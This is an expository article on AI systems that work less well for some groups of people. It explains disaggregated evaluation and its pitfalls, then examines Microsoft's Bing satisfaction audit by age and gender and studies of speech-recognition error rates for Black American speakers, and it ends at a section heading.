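# When AI systems work less well for some groups of people: documented cases and the problem of measuring them

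## What it means for an AI system to work less well for some people

Disparate functionality means that an AI system does its intended job less well for one group of people than for another. Speech software may get some speakers' words wrong more often than others', and a medical program may miss disease more often in some patients. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which researchers tested six object-classification systems on photographs of household goods from fifty countries. All six were substantially less accurate on pictures from lower-income countries and households.

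The people affected are those whose voice, face, body or request the system has to handle. They are often the system's users, but not always. A patient whose X-ray goes through diagnostic software, for example, never uses the software.

Researchers have several names for this. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software toolkit for assessing machine-learning models, uses "quality-of-service harms". *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses "capability fairness" for the opposite condition, in which a language model's performance is equal, "or justifiably different", across groups. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, lists "unequal performance across groups" separately from unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. The entry gives design decisions and biased training data as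 the causes. A definition used for measurement is better without the cause, since that is usually what people disagree about. The Fairlearn guide defines unfairness by its effect on people, because the possible causes are hard to tell apart and often make one another worse.

### Unequal allocation and demeaning portrayals

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with allocation, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home when software is used in the decision. Disparate functionality can occur even when nothing is being allocated. If a document search finds less for one person than for another, the first person has a worse tool, even though nobody has denied them anything. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) also distinguishes the two by timing. Poor service does harm as soon as the output appears, whereas an unfair allocation may come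 later, when somebody acts on the output.

Demeaning or stereotyped portrayals are a separate problem. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites image searches for "doctor" that returned more pictures of men than of women. A man and a woman who type the word may get the same pictures and find them equally useful, but the objection is to what the pictures lead people to believe about women.

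These harms often occur together. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles it covered. It mentions job-application videos, where an applicant whose words the software garbles gets poor service and may then miss out on the job. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which catalogues measures used in AI ethics, found that differences in errors and performance between groups can signal poor service, unfair allocation or demeaning portrayal, so a gap in scores is not enough to identify which harm has occurred.

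Poor service also harms people in ways that an error rate doesn't measure, and the 2022 review lists alienation, extra effort and lost benefit. The extra effort also distorts measurement, because a system appears to work better than it does when speakers have learned to talk differently for it.

### Disaggregated evaluation and the choices it forces

The standard way to look for disparate functionality is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. Barocas and colleagues show the need for it with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong scores 90% overall. An evaluator has to make several choices before carrying out a disaggregated evaluation, and each affects the result.

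Evaluations differ in their aim. The American Civil Liberties Union set out to show that Amazon's face recognition service had a performance gap between groups. A Stanford team that tested speech software also wanted to know why the gap existed. Even showing that a gap exists is hard. Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation "confirmatory" only if it tests clear hypotheses and accounts for every factor that can affect performance. They consider most of the well-known evaluations exploratory.

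Choosing which groups to compare is also difficult. Race and gender shape people's lives, but to sort people by them an evaluator must ask, trust official records that may be wrong, or guess from appearance. Skin tone and glasses raise fewer of these problems, but a difference in performance by skin tone doesn't establish a difference by race. Broad groups can also hide problems in narrower ones. A system can look acceptable for women and for older people but work poorly for older women.

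The choice of metric can also hide a gap. A face recognition system at an office door can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it mistakes one person for another and lets a stranger in, which puts the employer at risk. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise an employee, who is then stuck outside. An evaluator who counts only one kind of error will miss any gap in the other. How the evaluator reports a gap also affects how large it seems. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the evaluator can report the gap as nine percentage points or as a tenfold difference.

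Then there is the question of whose data to use:

- An existing collection is cheap, but it may contain few members of the groups in question and no record of who belongs to which.
- Pictures from the web usually carry a licence that the photographer chose, and the person in the picture did not.
- Records from the system's actual use reflect real conditions, though outsiders may not be allowed to use them.
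- New data from volunteers give the evaluator the most control, at the highest cost, and put the burden on the groups that are already worse served. In one study many people with disabilities could not record and upload the very samples that might have improved the system for them.

Practitioners find these choices difficult. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, and led seven of the teams through workshops on designing a disaggregated evaluation. The participants had trouble choosing metrics, deciding which groups mattered most and finding data. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue on their own in the two to six weeks between sessions, but none of the teams discussed the subject during that time.

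Developers also publish little of what they find. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports on AI models for how much detail they gave on seven kinds of social impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention and 3 a detailed account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while those by outside evaluators averaged 2.64. On performance gaps between groups, Google's release reports averaged 1.33, OpenAI's 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.67. The scores measure only detail, so a report with a high score may still describe a poor evaluation.

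### Fixed tests and real users

An evaluator can run a system on a fixed test set or study it with the people it serves. Every input in a test set has a known right answer. According to *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), this allows standardised comparison between models, but such tests reflect real use poorly and lose their value once the questions leak into training data.

User-facing evaluation judges a system by what its users do, say or achieve with it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues for this approach because outcomes for people depend on the user, the setting and the course of the interaction. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) notes that tools, memory and interface may affect performance more than the model does, so a score for the whole product doesn't measure the model alone. There may also be a person who can overrule the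 system, such as a guard at the office door.

An evaluator can measure gaps between groups using either a fixed set of questions or the questions real users ask. If every group gets the same questions, no group can score lower because it asked harder ones, but the test will miss any trouble the system has with the way a group phrases its own questions. Using real users' questions includes their phrasing, but the gap may then also reflect differences in what the groups ask.

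Users seldom report whether they got what they wanted, so evaluators use a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for what they want to know. A proxy misleads most when its link to the real thing differs between groups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial program that used past health-care costs as a proxy for patients' need for care. Racial groups differed in their access to care, so equal spending did not mean equal need, and the program's predictions were severely biased. Microsoft also had to deal with the difficulty of using proxies when it audited its search engine Bing, because clicks on search results are a proxy for satisfaction.

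### Confounders, mediators and misleading averages

Suppose that the older people in a lecture hall catch fewer of the speaker's words. Perhaps they arrived late and sat in the back rows. Distance is then a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and also affects performance, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of age. Seating everyone at the same distance would rightly remove that part of the gap. Or perhaps their hearing has declined with age. Hearing is then a mediator, a factor through which age affects performance. Comparing only people with equally good hearing would also shrink the gap, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the hall serves old and young people equally well.

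Barocas and colleagues give an example of each sort from face recognition. A US government evaluation found more false non-matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but according to its report, the groups may have differed in the time between the two photographs in each pair, which would be a confounder. In the other example, a system might fail on hairstyles that are more common among women. They argue that it is still reasonable to attribute that gap to gender, though an engineer would want to know about the hairstyles.

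Evaluators can hold factors such as lighting constant, but a test done only in good light will miss a fault that appears in poor light and affects people with darker skin most. Testing each group across a range of conditions gives more conclusive evidence, if the evaluator knows which conditions matter and has enough data for each.

Differences in what people ask of a system can mislead in the same way. Suppose an imaginary system succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, whoever is asking. Easy requests make up 80% of group A's requests and 40% of group B's. Group A's overall success rate is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, and group B's is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. This 12-point gap is a composition effect, meaning that it arises from the groups' different mixes of tasks, even though the system performs equally well for both groups on requests of the same difficulty. Statistical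 reweighting relies on the fact that the gap would vanish if both groups brought the same mix.

Equal averages can also hide a real difference. Suppose the system now does worse for group A on both kinds of request, with 78% success on the easy ones and 48% on the hard ones. Group A's average drops to 72%, which matches group B's only because group A makes a larger share of easy requests. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would find nothing wrong.

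| | Share of easy requests | Success on easy | Success on hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like requests treated alike: group A | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Like requests treated alike: group B | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Group A treated worse: group A | 80% | 78% | 48% | 72% |
| Group A treated worse: group B | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |

Whether to adjust for the difficulty of requests when comparing groups depends on why the requests are hard. If group B's requests involve more obscure subjects, the adjustment is fair. But if they are hard only because the system handles group B's dialect badly, the difficulty is itself the fault under study, and adjusting for it would hide that fault.

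In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyze several simple ways in which two populations can differ. In each case, even the best possible predictor could still perform unequally on at least one measure. They recommend that evaluators keep reporting results by group, but also state their assumptions about the causes and control for confounding where they can.

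### Three sources of a gap

A measured gap can come from the system, the population or the test, and often comes from more than one of them. This division follows Petersen and colleagues' work on medicine, but it applies just as well to search engines and chatbots.

A group's worse results come from the system itself when it could do better for that group with the information it receives. The training data may contain too few examples of the group, or the model may be too simple to capture how the groups differ. More data or a better model can help.

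The gap comes from the population when the groups bring different tasks or conditions, or when the task is harder in one of them. A forecaster who knows only the calendar and always predicts a dry day will be right 95% of the time in a town where it rains one day in twenty, and half the time where it rains every other day. Nobody could do better in either town with the same information. Similarly, abdominal ultrasound images are of lower quality in obese patients, so any software has less information to work with. Forcing equal scores in such a case means making the system worse for the group it serves well. That does not make the gap acceptable. Petersen and colleagues hold that developers can often close it with better measurements. They cite skin-disease software whose differences in performance between skin colours shrank strongly after further training on images with biopsy-confirmed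 diagnoses.

The test itself can cause a gap in scores when its sample or its answer key misrepresents a group. If one in ten of the yes-or-no answers in the key is wrong at random for one group and none are wrong for the others, a flawless system will score 90% for that group and 100% for the rest. Systematic errors are worse because they can hide a real gap as well as create a false one. For example, doctors are thought to underdiagnose coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels, mainly in women. If their diagnoses serve as the answer key, software that misses the same women will be marked correct in those cases.

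## Web search: Microsoft's audit of satisfaction by age and gender

People who get poor results from a search engine seldom tell the company. They try other words, click on something else or give up. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used records of this behaviour to check whether Microsoft's search engine Bing served some age groups, or one gender, worse than others. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft at the time, so they could use detailed internal logs that outside auditors normally don't see.

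The logs came from a random sample of people in the English-speaking US market who used Bing on a desktop or laptop computer during two weeks in February 2016. The team removed automated traffic and any query the user had not typed by hand. With these limits, differences in device, language, country or input method could not produce a gap. The remaining data covered 32 million search impressions (single views of a results page by one user), from 4 million users and 16 million distinct queries.

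Users had stated their age and gender when they registered, with gender recorded as male or female. About 51% were male. The ages were much less balanced, with 45% of users aged 55 to 74, 41% aged 35 to 54, 13% aged 18 to 34 and fewer than 1% under 18. The team left out anyone over 74.

### What clicks and reading time can stand for

Microsoft could not ask millions of people whether each search had satisfied them, so the audit relied on four behavioural proxies:

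- Graded utility is a statistical model's estimate of satisfaction, on four levels, from how the search turned out and how much effort it took.
- Reformulation rate is the share of queries that the user followed with a reworded query. A high rate suggests dissatisfaction.
- Page click count is the number of clicks on a results page.
- Successful click count is the number of clicked results on which the user then spent more than 30 seconds.

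These proxies can mislead even for a single user. Someone who clicks on six results may have found all of them interesting, or may have found the first five useless. The proxies can also distort comparisons between groups. If older people read more slowly, an older user may need more than 30 seconds to discover that a page is no good, while a younger one needs ten. Both searches have failed, but only the older user's visit counts as a success.

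*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a review of research on search engines and recommender systems, describes such a comparison as requiring "measurement invariance", which means that equally satisfied people must behave alike, whatever group they belong to. The review also points out that users can only click on what the system shows them, so a person may click often even if they would have preferred the results someone else received.

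### The raw gap between age groups

Groups also search for different things. In the Bing logs, 30% of older users and 13% of younger users issued navigational queries, which are meant to reach a particular website, such as a bank's. Younger users were more likely to issue rare queries, those in the bottom 30% of search traffic (39% did, against 30% of older users). Men and women differed far less, with 26% of men and 28% of women issuing navigational queries. A statistical comparison of the queries showed that the closer two groups were in age, the more alike their searches were.

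Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a search engine where people in their twenties account for 80% of traffic and people over fifty for 10%, and the older users ask far more often about planning for retirement. If the engine handles those queries badly, overall average satisfaction will hardly drop. Looking at retirement queries alone doesn't solve the problem, because someone starting a career and someone about to retire may type the same words and need different pages.

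For the raw comparison, the team averaged each measure over all the impressions of a query and then over queries, so that the most popular queries would not dominate. Older users did better on all four measures, and the differences were large. On successful clicks, for example, the youngest group scored 0 and the oldest 0.31. The team had rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, so the 0 means only that under-18s had the lowest value, not that they had no successful clicks.

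The averaging method probably made the age gap look bigger than an ordinary average would have. It counted each query equally, and with 32 million impressions spread over 16 million queries, a typical query had very few impressions. Rare queries therefore carried a lot of weight, and younger users issued more of them.

Men and women scored about the same on every measure. The paper does not treat this as proof of equal service, because a difference in queries or habits could have offset a real difference in satisfaction.

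### Matching nearly identical searches

To separate satisfaction from everything else, the team began with context matching, which means comparing searches that are almost identical except for who made them. It narrowed the data in four steps:

1. It kept only navigational queries, because their purpose is usually clear.
2. It kept only queries with at least ten impressions from each of the groups under comparison.
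3. For each query, it found the result on which users most often made their final successful click, meaning a visit of more than 30 seconds that ended the search. It then discarded every impression that had not ended on that result. The aim was to keep only users who wanted the same thing.
4. It kept only impressions with the same results page, down to the eighth result.

Matching left 1.2 million impressions, less than 4% of the original number, covering 19,000 distinct queries and 617,000 users. The measures varied much less with age in these data than before, and there was again no visible difference between men and women. The researchers concluded that the raw age gap was unlikely to reflect real differences in satisfaction. They argued that if Bing had been systematically underserving younger users, the same trend should have appeared in the matched data.

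That conclusion is too strong, because requiring a final successful click removes many of the failures that an audit should find. Suppose that 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people type the same query to find the same page, and that 900 of the older people reach it but only 600 of the younger ones do. The filter keeps only those 900 and 600 searches, all of them successful, so the gap of 30 percentage points disappears. The team meant to exclude people who wanted something else, but a search without the expected click may also come from someone who wanted that page and never found it.

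Barocas and colleagues, including Bing auditor Hanna Wallach, later described the same problem in face recognition. A system can identify a face only after other software has detected it in the picture. An evaluator who tests identification only on pictures with detected faces will miss any disparity in detection. The Bing auditors could have done a simple check by comparing the share of each group's searches that the success filter removed, but the audit paper does not report those shares.

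Requiring identical results pages also limits the method. Two people who typed the same words, wanted the same page and saw the same results received the same service from Bing, so any remaining gap between them would mostly reflect how they behave. The matched data are therefore better for testing the proxies than for testing the search engine. They are some evidence that age alone doesn't change the measures much, but only for easy searches that a single click can settle.

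Matching also excluded the searches where problems were most likely. Younger users issued fewer navigational queries, and since under-18s made up less than 1% of users, only a very popular query could collect ten impressions from them. Scores were better in the matched data than in the full data, which the authors attribute to the popularity of the remaining queries. They defend the restriction as reasonable where popular queries make up most of the traffic. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* praises the design for isolating the effect of the query, but warns that it may hide a real inequity if a disparity arises mainly in unmatched queries.

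### Adjusting for the difficulty of the query

The team's multilevel model avoids this loss of data. It adjusts for the topic and difficulty of a query by calculation, so the team could fit it to a random sample of 1.4 million impressions of every kind. For a single impression, the model is:

E[Y] = f⁻¹(α + βX)

Y is one of the four measures, such as graded utility, and E[Y] is its expected value. X is the difficulty of the query, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The intercept α sets the level for the easiest queries, and the slope β is the change as queries get harder. The function f⁻¹ keeps the prediction within the measure's possible range. It leaves graded utility unchanged, keeps the reformulation rate between 0 and 1, and prevents negative numbers of clicks.

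Every combination of age group, gender and topic has its own α and β. The model is "multilevel" because a further equation builds those values out of parts:

α = overall level + age effect + gender effect + topic effect + effect of the particular combination

The slope β has the same structure. The model treats the effects as draws from bell curves centred on zero. This pulls the estimates for combinations with little data towards the overall level, so a few odd recipe searches by teenagers cannot produce a huge effect.

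Suppose, as an invented example, that graded utility has an intercept of 0.6 for both age groups, with a slope of −0.3 for older users and −0.4 for younger users. Both groups score 0.6 on the easiest queries, but on the hardest, older users score 0.3 and younger users 0.2. A composition effect cannot explain that gap, because the two groups are being compared on queries of equal difficulty.

In the real results, scores fell as queries got harder and varied with the topic. Gender had little effect on any of the four measures, but age affected all of them. Older users had slightly higher values for graded utility and both kinds of click count. The age difference in successful clicks was larger for difficult queries. The researchers did not conclude that older users were more satisfied, because the model does not account for what a user wanted from a query.

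The estimate of difficulty also has weaknesses. The team ranked each group's queries by graded utility and then averaged a query's percentile positions across the groups' lists. Ranking within groups is sensible because it prevents a group that gives generously high scores from making its own queries look easy. But a query that only one group issues is ranked only against that group's other queries. If nearly all the queries from under-18s are hard, one in the middle of their list will still get a difficulty of about 0.5, the same as an easier query in the middle of an older group's list. The adjustment then leaves some of the composition effect in the result. Graded utility also depends partly on reading time, so slow readers could still distort the estimate.

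A more basic question is whether query difficulty is a confounder, because younger people search for more obscure things, or a mediator, because Bing poorly handles the way they phrase ordinary requests.

There is evidence that phrasing differs by age and gender. Yom-Tov (2018), in *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection*, analysed about 5.5 million Bing queries from a single day in March 2018. Average query length fell from 3.6 words in the youngest users to 2.9 in the oldest. Younger users were also more likely to type complete sentences, and they made more spelling mistakes (0.296 per word, against 0.230 for the oldest group). Women issued about 25% more queries of ten words or more than men did. The pattern for query length also appeared in five weeks of data from a consumer panel whose members used several search engines. Yom-Tov did not measure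 whether longer or misspelled queries got worse results, so the study shows only that query difficulty could help explain differences in satisfaction between groups.

A gap in satisfaction can help engineers improve a search engine even if query difficulty fully explains it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* interprets the Bing results as evidence that younger users were less satisfied because their queries were harder for Bing to answer, and recommends finding those queries and prioritizing improvements to their results. This need not make search worse for other users, since good results for one person don't leave fewer for anyone else.

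### Comparing searches in pairs

The audit's purpose was to learn whether one group was more satisfied than another, and for that the absolute level of satisfaction doesn't matter. The team therefore also compared searches directly. It took a random 10% of the queries that had at least ten impressions and came from at least three demographic groups, which gave about 62,000 queries, and drew 2.7 billion pairs of impressions from them. Both searches in a pair used the same query. A set of rules, applied in order, then decided which of the two users had been more satisfied:

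1. If only one user reworded the query, the other was more satisfied.
2. If that did not settle it, a difference of more than 0.4 in graded utility, which runs from −1 to 1, decided the matter.
3. Failing that, the user with at least three more successful clicks was more satisfied.
4. Failing that, a user had to be ahead by more than 0.2 in graded utility and by at least two successful clicks.
5. In all other cases the pair had no winner.

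The team wanted to count only differences too large for demographic habits to explain, so it set the threshold at 2.5 times the largest effect that age or gender had on a measure in the multilevel model. This discards many pairs but makes the labels on the rest more trustworthy.

The team used the labelled pairs to estimate how likely a user from one age group was to be more satisfied than a user from another. A probability of 0.5 would mean neither group had an advantage. Older users were more likely to be the more satisfied ones, and their advantage grew with the difference in age, but every probability was within a few hundredths of 0.5. Gender again had little effect.

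This approach keeps failed searches in the data, which makes it a useful check on the matching. The age difference stayed small, so the success filter cannot fully explain why the gap shrank. But the comparison still covers only queries that several groups share, so it omits searches that only young people make.

The rules are also less conservative than they look. The safety margin of 2.5 applies to graded utility and successful clicks, but the rule about rewording comes first and has no margin. If young people readily reword their queries because they find typing easy, this rule will mark them as dissatisfied each time they do.

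### The same pattern at a competitor

The team then applied the paired comparison to a leading competitor of Bing, which it did not name. It used one week of data from November 2011, supplied by comScore, an internet analytics company that records the online activity of a panel of volunteers. The data lacked the detailed signals in the Bing logs, so the team used only page clicks and declared a winner only when two searches differed by more than two clicks. Across 1.2 million pairs, it again found that older users were slightly more satisfied and that gender had little effect.

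The same small difference appeared in two products that different companies had developed independently. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore suspected that it came from some difference between the groups of users that their models did not include. Their main candidate was reading speed. Earlier laboratory research had found no substantial difference in reading time between older and younger people, but another study found one when the text mixed relevant and irrelevant material, as a page of search results often does.

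Their suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Two search engines can share a weakness, for instance if both learn mostly from the clicks of the same majority of users. Reading speed also cannot directly explain the competitor's result, because page clicks do not measure reading time. Some other habit of older users would have to explain it, such as opening more results before settling on one. The researchers also note that more clicking does not always mean more satisfaction. The competitor's data were more than four years older than Bing's.

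The researchers reported no difference in satisfaction between men and women. Older users appeared slightly more satisfied, but the researchers were not confident that this reflected a real difference in satisfaction. They called for new measures that are not affected by differences in habits between demographic groups and that avoid the expense of asking users directly.

### People missing from the logs

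Before making any comparisons, the team predicted each user's age and gender from their search history and discarded users whose stated details disagreed with the prediction. All the Bing results depend on this filter, which was meant to catch false or mistaken registrations. It would also exclude a 60-year-old who gave their age honestly but searches like a typical 25-year-old.

The filter is more likely to keep people whose searches are typical of their group. This probably exaggerates the differences in what groups search for, and therefore the raw gap. But it may also hide poor service, since the users it removes may be the ones the search engine serves badly, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. The paper does not report how many users the filter removed at each age. Running the analysis with and without those users would have shown how much the filter mattered.

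The audit also missed people who had already stopped using Bing. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modeled what can happen when badly served users leave and the company retrains its system on data from those who stay. In their model, a group's users in the next round are the current users who stay plus newcomers, and the share who stay falls as errors rise. A group that gets slightly worse service shrinks, so it has less influence on the retrained system. The system then serves the group worse, and more of its members leave.

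This can happen even if a system starts out fair. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers, and the system was similarly accurate for both. Random fluctuations left slightly fewer people in one group, and after 500 rounds of retraining the data contained almost nobody from that group.

The team also tested the idea with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of the software on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Then 1,000 online participants each copied ten tweets in one of the dialects with the software's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the software.

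Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate the long-term result. Under ordinary training, median satisfaction in the minority group was 3.7 and 70% of its users stayed. Under a training method that gives extra weight to the cases with the largest errors, the figures were 4.0 and 85%. The satisfaction ratings came from real people, but the departures were simulated. Participants were assigned a dialect regardless of how they spoke.

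If dissatisfied young people had left Bing in this way before February 2016, the young users in the logs would have been the more satisfied ones, and the audit would have underestimated the gap. Such departures could explain the small number of young users, but phone use could explain it just as well, because the audit excluded searches on phones. A two-week sample cannot distinguish these explanations, but following the same users for a year and counting who stopped using Bing would at least show whether dissatisfied users leave.

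Asking users for ratings can still leave dissatisfied users underrepresented in the data. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to estimate satisfaction from customer-service transcripts, whether or not the customer had answered the company's survey. Estimated satisfaction averaged 3.62 in the 537 conversations with a survey response and 2.91 in the 8,343 without one, so the survey overrepresented more satisfied customers.

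### Recommender systems and later uses of behavioural signals

Recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products, raise similar questions, but researchers can study many of them without a company's private logs. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tested standard recommendation algorithms on public records of film ratings and music listening. They scored each list of recommendations by whether items the user was known to have liked or played appeared near the top. Accuracy differed between men and women, and in some of the data between age groups. The group that got better recommendations varied, and it was only sometimes the larger one.

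Users with a longer history give a recommender more to learn from, so Ekstrand and colleagues checked whether the amount of data per user explained the gap between groups, but it did not. Training the algorithms on equal numbers of men and women reduced the gap considerably, which suggests that the make-up of the training data is one cause. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* treats this balancing as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a remedy, since a company would probably not want to throw away good data about the larger group.

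*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated and extended the study. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, and accuracy fell with age. The age trend is the opposite of Bing's, so neither result supports a general rule about how well such systems serve older people. How much people used the service and how popular their choices were also strongly predicted accuracy.

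This kind of test tends to produce higher scores for people with mainstream tastes, because it counts a recommendation as correct only if the user has already rated or played the item. If the system suggests an obscure film that the user would love but has never heard of, the test counts it as an error. If one group's tastes are less mainstream, the test can therefore show a gap that its members would not notice when using the system.

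Researchers still infer satisfaction from behaviour, and they now do so for the AI-written summaries that appear alongside ordinary search results. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) predicts how satisfied people are with these summaries from how long they view them, which documents they look at and click on, and whether they search again. An audit of such summaries by age would again face the problem of slow readers, because viewing time is one of the signals. Clicks would be even harder to interpret than they were in 2016, because neither a user who finds the answer in the summary nor one who gives up has a reason to click on anything.

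## Speech recognition and Black American speakers

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos and control their phones, and doctors use it to write medical records. To check its accuracy, a person listens to a recording, types out what the speaker said and compares this with the software's version. This is easier than checking a search engine, where testers have to infer from users' clicks whether a search worked.

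The standard score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with other words (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions), and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "my mother was a teacher in Rochester" and the software writes "my mother was teacher in the roster". It left out "a", added "the" and replaced "Rochester" with "roster". That makes three errors in seven words, a rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words that nobody said. Every error also counts equally, although losing the "a" does no harm here and losing the name of the city might.

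### Five commercial systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection that linguists recorded to study how people talk. The team used those from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. The interviews with white speakers came from the Voices of California collection and were from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

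The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. It then matched the two groups' snippets by length and by the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours of speech in all.

All five systems had higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers, averaging 0.35 and 0.19. Microsoft's was the most accurate overall, with 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23. Very bad transcripts, with an error rate above 0.5, made up 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

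### The search for a cause

Speech recognition software at that time generally combined two models. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimated which sounds a speaker made. A language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which model was responsible for the gap.

The researchers first checked vocabulary, since software cannot write a word missing from its word list. The companies' lists were not available, so the team collected every word each system had written in its transcripts. The words collected from Google's system included 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used. The other systems' figures were similar, so missing words could not explain the gap.

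Next they looked at word order and grammar, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, based on the probability the model gives each word after the words before it. If a model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team had no access to the companies' language models, so it used three public ones, including GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', and the Black speakers' words were also easier for the other two models to predict.

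The Black speakers' wording was no harder to predict on average, but language models can still have trouble with the grammar of African American English, which many of these speakers used. This dialect has its own consistent grammar and pronunciation, and a speaker can leave out "is" or "are". GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black speakers used fewer different words overall (5,651, against 6,280 for the white speakers), which makes speech easier to predict and may have outweighed the effect of the dialect.

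The team also measured how much speakers used the dialect. A linguist counted dialect features in 150 snippets, 50 from each of the three places with Black speakers, and divided each count by the number of words in the snippet to get its "dialect density". One 13-word snippet had five features, for example, so its density was 0.38. The average snippet had 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones.

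| Place | Speakers | Recording | Average dialect density | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 2004, cassette tape | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 2016, digital | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 2016, digital | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 2014, digital | not measured | 0.18 |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 2017, digital | not measured | 0.15 |

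Error rates rose with dialect density, and in Rochester, where people used few of the dialect's features, the software did almost as well as in California. Princeville had the highest density but also the only tape recordings, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its errors. Washington and Rochester are easier to compare because linguists recorded speakers in both cities digitally in the same year. Washington had the higher dialect density and more errors. But with only 13 speakers from Rochester, the difference could be due to the particular people in the sample.

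Finally, the team compared error rates on 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Microsoft's error rate on these phrases was 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers. The averages across the five systems were about 0.19 and 0.10. Since the words were the same, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because their training data contained too little speech from Black people.

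### Grammar matters too

The identical phrases show that a gap exists even when the wording is the same. They are weaker evidence that wording makes no difference, because phrases that both groups use are unlikely to include much of the dialect's grammar. The error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers in both comparisons, but the gap was 16 percentage points on the full snippets and only about 10 on the identical phrases. The gap may be smaller because short, common phrases are easier for everyone, but grammar may also be part of the explanation.

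Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied how well software transcribes the "habitual be" of African American English. "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. In recorded interviews with Black speakers, Google's software correctly transcribed 33% of habitual uses of "be" and 72% of other uses. DeepSpeech, a free program, correctly transcribed 8% and 39%. The gap between habitual and other uses remained after the researchers accounted for background noise and speaking speed.

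In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) compared the effects of a grammatical feature, leaving out "is" or "are", and a pronunciation feature, shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test". They tested five freely available systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 Black speakers. Among utterances without words like "test", those that left out "is" or "are" had error rates 10 to 14 percentage points higher across the five systems. Among utterances with such words, the difference was 3 to 9 points. The systems were more likely to get a word wrong when its ending was shortened, but this raised the error rate of the whole utterance by about 3 points at most.

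These comparisons included only Black speakers, so they do not show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers is due to grammar. Speakers who leave out "is" may also use other features of the dialect in the same sentence. The systems were also small or old. But the result is hard to explain if the acoustic models are the only problem.

The scoring can also create errors. The collection's human transcripts use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation, so software that writes "test" as "tes", the way the speaker said it, is marked wrong. The transcripts do keep the dialect's grammar, so if a speaker says "she happy" and the software writes "she is happy", that counts as one error in two words. A user dictating a text message might not mind the added "is", but a court would want the words as spoken. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote where "is" was missing,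 so it is unclear how many of the extra errors came from software adding it.

### The tape recordings from Princeville

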